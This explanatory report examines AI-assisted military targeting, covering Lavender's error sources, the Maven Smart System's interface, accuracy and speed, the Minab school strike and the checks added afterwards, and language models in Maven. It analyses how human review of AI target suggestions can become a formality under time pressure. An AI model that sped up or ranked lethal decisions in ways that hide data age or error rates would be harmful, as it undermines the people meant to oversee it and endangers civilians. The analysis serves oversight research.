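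One soldier told the Post that his unit used another tool to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings. The software counted phones connecting to a nearby tower, divided by the usual number of residents, and showed green if the result was 25% or less. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 residents, 400 people remain, but 180 are children without phones or adults whose batteries are dead. The software counts the other 220 and shows green at 22%, although the true figure is 40%. A commander who sees only the colour can't spot the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

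### What a reviewer needs to contest a score

Suppose Lavender gives a score of 83 to two men, a militant and a civil defence worker. A reviewer who sees only the score has no reason to treat them differently, and can only accept both, refuse both or choose at random. Demanding a higher score would only raise the threshold, which the system can do without a reviewer.

To tell the two men apart, the reviewer needs evidence that is more common among mistakes than among correct results. Bayes' rule gives the effect:

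odds of a mistake after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | mistake) / P(evidence | correct)

With a 10% error rate, the odds of a mistake start at 1 to 9. Suppose that all the militants are men and, to use an invented figure, that 85% of the people wrongly marked are men too. Hearing a male voice then multiplies the odds by 0.85, which lowers the chance of a mistake only from 10% to 8.6%. The check catches women on the list but gives the reviewer little evidence about whether a man was wrongly marked. Suppose instead that nobody has confirmed in two years who uses the phone, and that records this old are six times as common among mistakes as among correct results. The original odds would then rise to 6 to 9, a 40% chance of a mistake.

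Old phone records are a realistic example. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. A male voice would pass the army's check in every such case. Comparing the voice with an earlier recording of the suspect, if one existed, would test whether he was still using the phone.

Abraham's sources described several causes of error, each of which calls for different information.

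| Reported cause of error | What the display would need to show | What the reviewer could then check |
|---|---|---|
| A militant passed on his phone | When someone last confirmed who used it | Whether the current user's voice matches |
| A civilian shares a militant's name and nickname | Which records the program joined, and why | Age, address and family |
| A police officer or civil defence worker communicates like a militant | The signals that raised the score, and the person's job as evidence against | Whether anything points to a military role |
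| A relative is often in contact with a militant | The contacts behind the score and the family tie | Whether any suspicion remains without those contacts |
| Officers lowered the threshold | The threshold and the measured error rate near this score | Whether a borderline case has enough other support |

The list of signals must accurately show what produced the score, or the reviewer will investigate the wrong ones. It should also group signals that depend on the same phone. The confidence figure should come from recent checks of people with similar scores, because the score measures likeness.

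Evidence that a person is not a militant will probably be the hardest to supply. A program that looks for resemblance to militants can work without collecting signs of civilian life, and positive-unlabelled learning does not require anyone to label confirmed civilians. Designers would have to add such evidence deliberately, for example from hospital payrolls or lists of civil defence staff. A person's absence from these records should not count as evidence that they are a militant, since many civilians are not on any list.

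None of this would help a reviewer who lacks the authority to refuse, or reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions. In the opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that commanders can approve each strike in isolation while the strikes together kill on an enormous scale, so a sign-off in seconds reveals little about who is dying or why. Better displays would not answer that objection, because the permitted number of civilian deaths is a policy, not a scoring error. They also would not detect a rising error rate. To do that, the army would have to keep drawing random samples of approved targets, including after every threshold change, and have investigators check them against evidence that Lavender had not used.

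## What the Maven Smart System shows its users

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for finding targets and arranging strikes on them. Outsiders know more about its interface than about Lavender's, because Pentagon officials and the main supplier, the American company Palantir, have demonstrated it in public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the platform from Project Maven, the wider programme that the Pentagon began in 2017. The programme's image-recognition models label objects, and the platform displays those labels alongside other data.

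*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US combatant command was using the Maven Smart System by March 2026. NATO bought its own version in spring 2025, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS used that rate to estimate that there are now about 80,000 users, though nobody has published a count.

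*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the platform helped to choose and prioritise targets in the war with Iran, in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Changes to the platform came later, after a strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

### From a camera feed to a strike

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in summer 2020. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers looked at the picture and confirmed the suggestion, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

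The platform now draws on far more data. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models search the pictures and video, and the screen shows a yellow box around each potential target.

Users can choose what to look for. In a demonstration that Manson described in Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a user could ask for ships, see a box around each one, and then narrow the search to warships. Blue boxes marked schools, hospitals and friendly forces, which users must not hit.

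The developers arrived at the yellow box through some trial and error. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first labels, on drone video from Somalia, flickered on and off because the model processed each frame separately. Analysts found them distracting and soon stopped using them. The developers also had to choose between a box and a solid blob, which might have covered a weapon on someone's shoulder and so hidden the evidence an analyst would need to check the label.

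An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. In this step, which CSIS calls human validation, the analyst decides what the object is, but not whether it is a lawful target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers narrowed the list to lawful targets in a separate step during Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform.

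Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026. One click added a detected vehicle to a target board, a shared list whose columns show how far each target has progressed. The software then proposed and ranked aircraft or other weapons that could hit the vehicle, and the user compared them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

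AI helped find targets before it helped rank them. In February 2024, after algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes, an official told Manson that AI was not ready to recommend the order of attack. Klare writes that two years later, commanders could get target lists ranked by strategic importance with help from a language model.

The strike request goes up the chain of command for approval. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes a May 2026 discussion between Rozouvan and Palantir representatives about how much of this process software could take over. Rozouvan understood that in some configurations a person approves the target and the system makes all the connections from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet, which has much less room for evidence than a headquarters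 screen.

After the strike, users watch the result on the same feeds, and the platform can store their damage assessments. An assessment that records only "vehicle destroyed" will not correct a wrong label.

Manson told Hendrix that the developers had counted six points in a targeting cycle where a person took part. With the platform, computers replaced the person at three of these points, and the person became a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

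### What an analyst can check on the screen

The image itself is the best-documented aid to checking Maven's labels. Each label appears on the image, so an analyst can look at the object and disagree. But Probasco notes that the platform can show different screens to people with different roles or security clearances. It is unclear whether the commander who approves a strike sees the image. In Gaza, information about sources reportedly was not passed beyond the analyst.

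Users can also switch between sensor types on one map. This is the closest the platform comes to an independent check, and it works only if a second sensor recently covered the same spot.

The blue boxes are only as reliable as the list they come from. A building without a blue box looks the same whether someone checked it yesterday or nobody has ever checked it. Public descriptions do not explain who updates the list or whether users can see when someone last reviewed an entry.

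Some of the data does come with dates. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to send Ukraine "points of interest", its cautious term for possible targets, and these often included a time stamp, according to Kraus. But a time stamp on a new satellite picture does not show an analyst the age of the database entry that identifies a building in it.

The largest gap in the public account of Maven is the lack of information about confidence scores. Such systems normally draw a box around an object only when its score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. CSIS gives the fullest description of the platform, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents, but does not mention scores or thresholds. Analysts may well see them. If they do not, a barely detected tank and an obvious one look equally certain to them, because both get the same yellow box.

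A cruder control lets users select which algorithms to run. Probasco found that operators had deliberately switched off some whose accuracy had fallen.

The evidence about logs is second-hand. People told Manson that every piece of data carries a tag and that an investigator could trace it through the system. This might show where a wrong coordinate came from. The log would show more about human control if it also recorded which images a reviewer opened and for how long, but no such record is publicly known.

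| Feature | Public status | Where it appears | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image behind the label | Documented | CSIS, Probasco | Whether the approving commander sees it |
| Several sensors on one map | Documented | CSIS | Whether the display shows the age of each source |
| No-strike zones | A reporter saw them in a military demonstration | Bloomberg | Who updates them, and how often |
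| Comparison of strike options | Shown in Pentagon demonstrations, including one at a company event | CSIS | How the software weighs the factors |
| Approval by phone or tablet | Trials described after talks with the company | Rozouvan | What evidence fits on the small screen |
| Tagged data for audits | Second-hand claim | Hendrix | Whether logs record how people checked |
| Confidence values and thresholds | Unknown | No public description found | Whether users see or can set them |

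Almost every feature in the table displays data. None explains why a model labelled an object a tank, and there is no public evidence of heatmaps or anything similar. The comparison of strike options is the closest to an explanation, because time, distance and fuel are probably among the reasons for the ranking. The students in Mercado's study saw similar reasons when they chose between vehicle plans. But these reasons help a user decide how to strike an object that someone has already judged to be a target.

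### How often the labels are right

The best-known accuracy figures date from early 2024. Bloomberg reported that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy could fall to 30% when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the system had to find a new type of object. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says one reason is that much of the training data showed deserts.

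It is unclear what "60% of the time" measures. It could be recall, the share of real tanks that the model finds, or precision, the share of its "tank" labels that are right:

recall = tanks labelled "tank" / all tanks in the images

precision = tanks labelled "tank" / all objects labelled "tank"

Low precision and low recall call for different checks. If precision is 60%, four in ten labels are wrong, but an analyst can reject them by looking carefully at each box. If recall is 60%, four in ten tanks have no box, so an analyst who reviews only the boxes will find at most 60 of every 100 tanks, or 30 in snow.

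An analyst who also searches the rest of the image can do much better. If the 84% and the 60% are both recall, and the person and the model miss tanks independently, together they would miss 0.16 × 0.4, or about 6%, of the tanks and find 94%. In practice both probably miss the same badly hidden tanks, so they would find fewer than that.

Usually, though, nobody can search the rest. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. A model that finds 60% of the tanks is a large improvement when no person would otherwise have opened the picture. The model can also detect things that people miss in pictures they are watching. During an early raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, although more than half of Maven's detections were wrong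 at that stage, according to Kraus.

CSIS writes that the platform has improved dramatically since the 2024 figures, but gives no newer accuracy rate. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the models performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In its first ten months of helping Ukraine, the platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement, or about one every six days. These updates probably raised accuracy, but they also meant that what an analyst had learned about the software's mistakes could be out of date within a week. This is a problem for Wood's view that users learn when to trust a system by training with it.

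### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about the platform's efficiency comes from Probasco, who reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in Scarlet Dragon matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She based her study on interviews and on watching an exercise in June 2023.

If both cells handled the same number of targets in the same time, the staff time for each target fell by 99%. This does not mean that checking fell by 99%, because much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, recalled that before such software his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Applied to the cell of 2,000, his figure gives

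2,000 × 0.03 = 60

people's worth of analysis. If all 20 people in the new cell did nothing but analyse, they would supply a third as much. Cukor was speaking loosely, and not about that cell. Even so, on an assumption this favourable to the platform, people spend two-thirds less time thinking about each target.

Army leaders wanted to go faster still, and set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* turns this into one decision every 3.6 seconds. That is the interval between decisions for the whole unit, and people working in parallel would each have longer. With n reviewers and D decisions an hour, the time for each decision is

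t = 3,600 × n / D seconds

If all 20 people reviewed targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If only five did, because the others were handling weapons and communications, each decision would get 18 seconds. Checking each decision for ten minutes would require about 167 reviewers.

The average may mislead, because the goal includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 decisions are easy dismissals that take 20 seconds each. Together they would take five of the 20 hours of staff time, leaving nine minutes for each of the other 100. Reviewers could therefore check hard cases properly, provided that a conflict warning or a visible confidence score shows them which cases are hard.

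The exercise also carried different risks from war, because units fired at practice targets. The corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison with 2003 covers staff numbers and output, but not how many wrong targets either cell accepted.

### Whether speed has cost rigour

CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", mainly because people can validate the AI's labels in the interface. There is a good case for this view, since staff who once copied coordinates between eight or nine systems could mistype them, and an analyst with every sensor on one screen can check a label against more information than an analyst with a stack of printouts. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) that targeting is "a very bureaucratic, large-scale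 doctrinal process", so much of the checking may happen away from the screen.

CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, likewise argued in 2026 that similar tools could speed up ammunition supply and air planning while keeping quality and human judgement, but this is a forecast about other tasks. For targeting, supporters have published evidence of speed and descriptions of the interface that lets reviewers validate labels, but no measure of how often reviewers catch a wrong one.

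Critics expect the review to exist in name only. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who fears that automation bias could turn approval into "a mere formality". *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and calls for allied governments to redesign it and agree which judgements must stay human. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson objects that assuring people a human will always decide leaves out whether that person had enough time, and whether they would doubt the machine before doubting themselves.

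The most direct evidence for the critics is one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm, which Kraus takes from Manson's book: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The phrase suggests that the officer approved labels without checking them, but an officer looking at a column of obvious tanks would also accept quickly, and would be right to. Nobody can tell which happened without knowing how many of the labels were wrong.

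A more troubling case is a strike in Syria in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

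The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it, and a more accurate model would have drawn the same box. The case shows how a correct label can lead to a strike on people nobody has identified. It can't establish that the software caused the mistake, because there is no public information about what else the commander saw or how long he had.

Shabibi also compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival in December 2017, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

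| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third. That increase is hard to reconcile with a promise that AI would make strikes more precise, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the harm. President Trump had recently designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where the earlier requirement of near certainty no longer applied. The operators had also found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it, so they were not using it for part of the "after" period. Shabibi accepts that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions almost impossible.

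Manson told Hendrix that, to settle the matter, the military would have to disclose information such as how long people take over each decision and how many sources they use to corroborate each target. The military could also use the Scarlet Dragon exercises to measure, with little extra effort, the share of deliberately planted wrong labels that soldiers accept.

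## The Minab school strike and the checks added afterwards

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. The local prosecutor's final figure, in April, was 156, including 120 schoolchildren. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

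The building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American target records apparently still listed it as a military site about ten years after a wall had separated it from the compound. This record is a real counterpart to the outdated depot entry in the tank example, and journalists have traced much of its history.

### The unpublished Pentagon inquiry

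The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the strike. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that the US had made a targeting mistake while attacking the base next door. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). TribLive carried a similar account from an official and a second person briefed on the findings. Both reports rely on anonymous sources describing an unfinished investigation, so their agreement is only limited confirmation.

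On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In November, the Pentagon still described its investigation as ongoing.

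In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the school building was the intended point of impact. It also concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian, and that the attack was a war crime.

According to both the mission and the leaked findings, the missile hit the place officers had chosen, so the error was in choosing the target. Whether that choice was reckless or an honest mistake depends partly on what the officers could see about the age and source of their information.

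### A school in a military database

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that satellite pictures show a wall separating the school from the compound since 2015, new entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area in 2017.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

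That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Each of the thousands of possible targets has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for the school's entry probably lay with either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA itself. If insiders are unsure who was responsible, the analyst who wrote the 2019 note may not have known whom to tell.

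The DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned of long-standing deficiencies. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, and that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The Minab entry was therefore probably not a rare exception.

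The table sets the changes at the site beside what happened to the information about them.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appears between the school and the compound | Amnesty International, in Livingstone |
| 2017 | A play area is visible from above | The Post |
| 2019 | An analyst records the changes in an unconnected tool | The Decoder, from the Los Angeles Times |
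| About 2019 | Date of the images reportedly used for the strike | The Decoder, from the New York Times |
| 2022 | More walls separate a building that is now a clinic | The Post |
| February 2026 | Officers create coordinates from outdated DIA data | The New York Times |

If the images were seven years old, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. Someone could have recognised a school in them, but an entry described the place as military.

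A commentator writing as dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests how the entry could have lasted so long. Before 2013 the compound was a legitimate target. In a plan for a possible war, planners probably gave the whole facility one number and listed separate aim points within it, including one on the building that later became the school. This is an outsider's inference, but it would explain why repeated reviews failed, since a reviewer could confirm that the entry still referred to a naval compound and leave the aim point unchanged.

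### Whether anyone vetted the target

American doctrine makes target vetting optional, according to The Decoder. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. But three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale.

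Legal advisers also review each target, and approval usually comes from a three-star commander, but these steps cannot replace vetting. A lawyer who sees a building listed as a "naval facility" can judge whether a naval facility is a lawful target, but needs someone else to establish that the building is still a naval facility.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could have the target studied more closely with software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. The former officials and other sources he interviewed did not know whether anyone had requested this for Minab.

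The weakness in this sequence is that the software is good at spotting small changes, but nobody uses it until a person has noticed something wrong. At Minab, the reviewers had an entry that gave them little reason to look.

### A warning that users may have ignored

CNN reported on 7 July that people using military intelligence systems ignored warnings that the data on the target was old. This seems to conflict with the Los Angeles Times account, in which the crucial note stayed in an unconnected tool. Both accounts could be true if the warnings concerned only the age of the entry, while the note described what had changed. Such warnings would not tell an analyst that the building is a school, and they would soon seem routine where old entries are common.

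The two accounts call for different remedies. If the note never arrived, the military needs to connect its databases. If a warning arrived and people dismissed it, connecting the databases might only have given them a second warning to dismiss. The military would then also need a rule that keeps a target off the strike list until someone has resolved the warning.

The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that AI targeting platforms can already flag the age of data and prompt users to obtain newer images. If someone did feed outdated data into the platform, the institute considers this a preventable failure in how the military configured the software. The argument depends on how the military had set up its system, which officials have not disclosed. But if CNN is right, at least one such flag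 was working and made no difference.

### What part Maven played

The case for blaming people and old records is strong. Albergotti's sources said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the US had compiled over decades. They described AI as useful mainly for finding unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Lawfare also argues that the main problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets. It says the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but needs an institutional commitment to using them.

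Other reports give the Maven Smart System a larger role. The Post reported that as planning advanced, Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Decoder reported that the system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In September, Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'Kill Chain' That Destroyed an Iranian School* reported that officials described "a cascade of preventable failures", including gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.

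No published evidence shows whether Maven recommended the school as a target, or whether officers took it from an old plan and used Maven only to schedule the strike. Even if Maven recommended it, the recommendation may have been the old database entry with a new rank. That could still mislead an officer, who may assume that a site near the top of a list produced that morning was identified just as recently. The ranking would then have hidden the age of the information without adding evidence about the building.

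Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but that it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. One of those conditions is the number of targets. Bloomberg's sources said that in the last days of February President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to compile targets. Software that produces a target in seconds makes it easier to meet such a request without adding reviewers.

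Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but the military had AI tools during the planning and they did not prevent the strike. Even a capable model can find a school only if someone asks it to search and gives it access to the relevant sources.

Military Times connected the strike with a different limitation, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in pictures. It quoted a Ukrainian who said that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. That problem has little bearing on Minab, where the building was in plain view. Even a model that recognised objects perfectly might still have relied on the wrong entry for the school.

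Maven's logs could resolve much of this dispute. They might show whether the system suggested the school and where the coordinates came from.

### Testing the new checks against the Minab error

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting from September. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Nobody has published a test of how many outdated entries these changes catch.

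A reassessment would probably have exposed the Minab error if Maven had had access to the tool containing the 2019 note. If Maven had checked only the DIA entry again, it would still have identified the site as military. The published description of the changes does not mention a connection to that tool or to the other unlinked databases.

Software can likewise flag an inconsistency only if it has two pieces of information that disagree. Some information about the Minab target did conflict. Besides the note, one person told the Post that the building had appeared as a factory, another described an arms depot target in the same area, and other reports referred to a naval facility. Maven might have flagged these differences if they appeared in its data and not just in people's memories.

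A flag must also be rare enough for people to take it seriously. Suppose, as an invented example, that five of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites, and that the software flags four of the five along with 10% of the rest. Analysts would receive about 104 flags, with about 25 harmless ones for every real mistake. Under pressure, they might start clearing them all without checking them properly. At half an hour each, proper checks would take 52 hours, or a little over five hours for a team of ten. The team would have time for this if a flag stopped the strike until someone completed the check, but could easily skip the checks if a flag were only a coloured mark on the screen. Officials have not said whether Maven's flags can block a target.

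Checking targets against public information is the change most likely to have exposed this error. The school had a website and social media accounts, and Albergotti notes that Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. These sources did not come from the DIA, so they were unlikely to repeat its mistake. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. A program could have done this for every planned target before the war.

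This check would be less reliable elsewhere. A village school may have no website, so a missing listing doesn't show that a building isn't a school. An enemy could also register a weapons store as a school. After the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iranian forces fired missiles from schools, and an officer who believed this might dismiss a school listing as cover. Officers would therefore have to respond to a listing by looking more closely, for example at recent images of who used the entrances, rather than automatically ruling a strike in or out.

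Public information might also have helped after the first missiles landed. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, reconstructed the day with Sky News and put the first strikes at about 11:22 a.m. Iranian outlets were calling the building a girls' school from 1:47 p.m., and further strikes hit the area at about 2:30 p.m. The group argues that US forces had a chance to reassess the target before the later strikes. Even if software had found the reports at once, an officer would have had about 40 minutes to confirm them and call off those strikes. That is a short time, but much longer than the minute the Patriot crew had in 2003.

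A new image could have shown the play area and the separate entrances, but software could have detected the change only by comparing it with an image from 2013 or earlier, when the building was still part of the base. The school's wall, entrances and play area would have appeared in images from both 2019 and February 2026. Comparing those two might have revealed the clinic's newer walls, but it would have given no reason to flag the school. Analysts could therefore follow a rule that requires only a recent image and still miss the school, unless a person or program also checks what the building is now.

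| Reported change | Would it have exposed the error? | What it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessing the intelligence | Only with new sources | The 2019 note or other evidence from outside the DIA entry |
| Flagging inconsistencies | Possibly | Two conflicting sources, and a person who acted on the flag |
| Adding public information | Probably | A match between the school's listing and the target's coordinates |
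| Refreshing planned targets | Probably, if someone examined the building's present use | A recent image, and an older one from before the wall |

If Maven proposes a target from the DIA entry and another AI model checks the proposal against the same entry, their agreement gives the officer almost no new information. A second model is useful if it searches other sources, or if it has instructions to look for evidence that the target is civilian.

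### An official record that Maven cannot correct

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. According to The Yeshiva World, it also cannot correct outdated information in the military's official databases. This restriction is sensible because a program that could rewrite entries might relabel a real weapons store as a school based on a false listing, and the error would reach every other user.

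But the restriction means that catching an error once may not remove it. If an analyst rejects the school in Maven and nobody changes MIDB, the old entry can return in the next plan. Let q be the chance that the new checks catch a false entry each time someone uses it. If the results are independent, the chance of catching it on all n occasions is

qⁿ

With q = 90%, the checks would have only about a 35% chance of catching the entry on all ten occasions. This figure assumes that the results are independent, but real results would not be fully so. If the checks miss an entry once because it has no online listing, they will probably miss it again for the same reason.

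A safer arrangement would let Maven send a proposed correction to the agency responsible for the entry and keep the target on hold until a named person there accepts or rejects it. The 2019 analyst needed a route like this. MARS might provide one, but false entries could carry over into the newer database, so somebody would still have to check the old entries during the transfer.

### Fewer people to do the checking

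While the military was adding software, it had fewer people whose main job was to prevent civilian deaths. After strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a 2019 law directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration created a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Its teams help commanders plan targets and make sure the targets are military sites. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth cut these teams by 90%.

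An inspector general's report found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws on civilian casualties. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed the cuts among the failures that led to the Minab strike. In November, Representative Thomas Massie cited the attack in an article of impeachment against Hegseth and alleged that the changes had contributed to the deaths. No published account says whether a full team would have reviewed this target, so the effect of the cuts on this strike is uncertain. But these teams were meant to ask whether the building was still military, and nobody appears to have answered that correctly.

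The shortage goes beyond those teams. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Just Security warns that reliance on AI may also erode people's skills and independent judgement. If so, the military could lose the expertise it needs to question Maven's output as the software takes on more of the work.

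Members of Congress heard similar concerns on 16 September. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including staff from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements can be true, because a person can make the final decision without having had time to verify the target.

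The Post reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day over 12 days. Checking every target at that rate would take about 29 analysts a day on eight-hour shifts if each check took half an hour, a figure chosen for illustration. It would take about 290 if each check took five hours, the longest vetting time reported for Gaza. Either number could be difficult to find at short notice, especially in a profession that Shanahan describes as withered, but a large military could supply it if it planned for it.

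The need for speed is also a weaker excuse for inadequate checks on fixed targets than on moving ones. A missile launcher may drive away while an analyst waits for a second image, but analysts could have checked the school at any time in the ten years before the war.

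## Language-model assistants: citations and stated reasoning

A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to what a user types. In a military headquarters it can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about them and draft courses of action, which are plans for a commander to choose between. Its output is harder to check than a label such as "battle tank, 85%", because one paragraph may contain a dozen claims from different sources.

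Suppose the analyst assessing the suspected tank asks an assistant about the depot beside it. The assistant replies: "The site is a military vehicle depot. Traffic has increased this month. A strike would slow the enemy's resupply." The first sentence might come from a database entry and the second from a satellite report, while the third is the model's inference. All three look equally certain, and the analyst can't see what the model left out.

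Designers mainly offer two aids for checking an assistant's reply. Citations link a claim to a source. Stated reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before its answer.

### Language models in Maven

Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to CSIS, users of the Maven Smart System reach language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's data and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions that run on a language model without writing code. A former technology chief for Maven said the models could find patterns over time in thousands of image detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions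 and develop courses of action.

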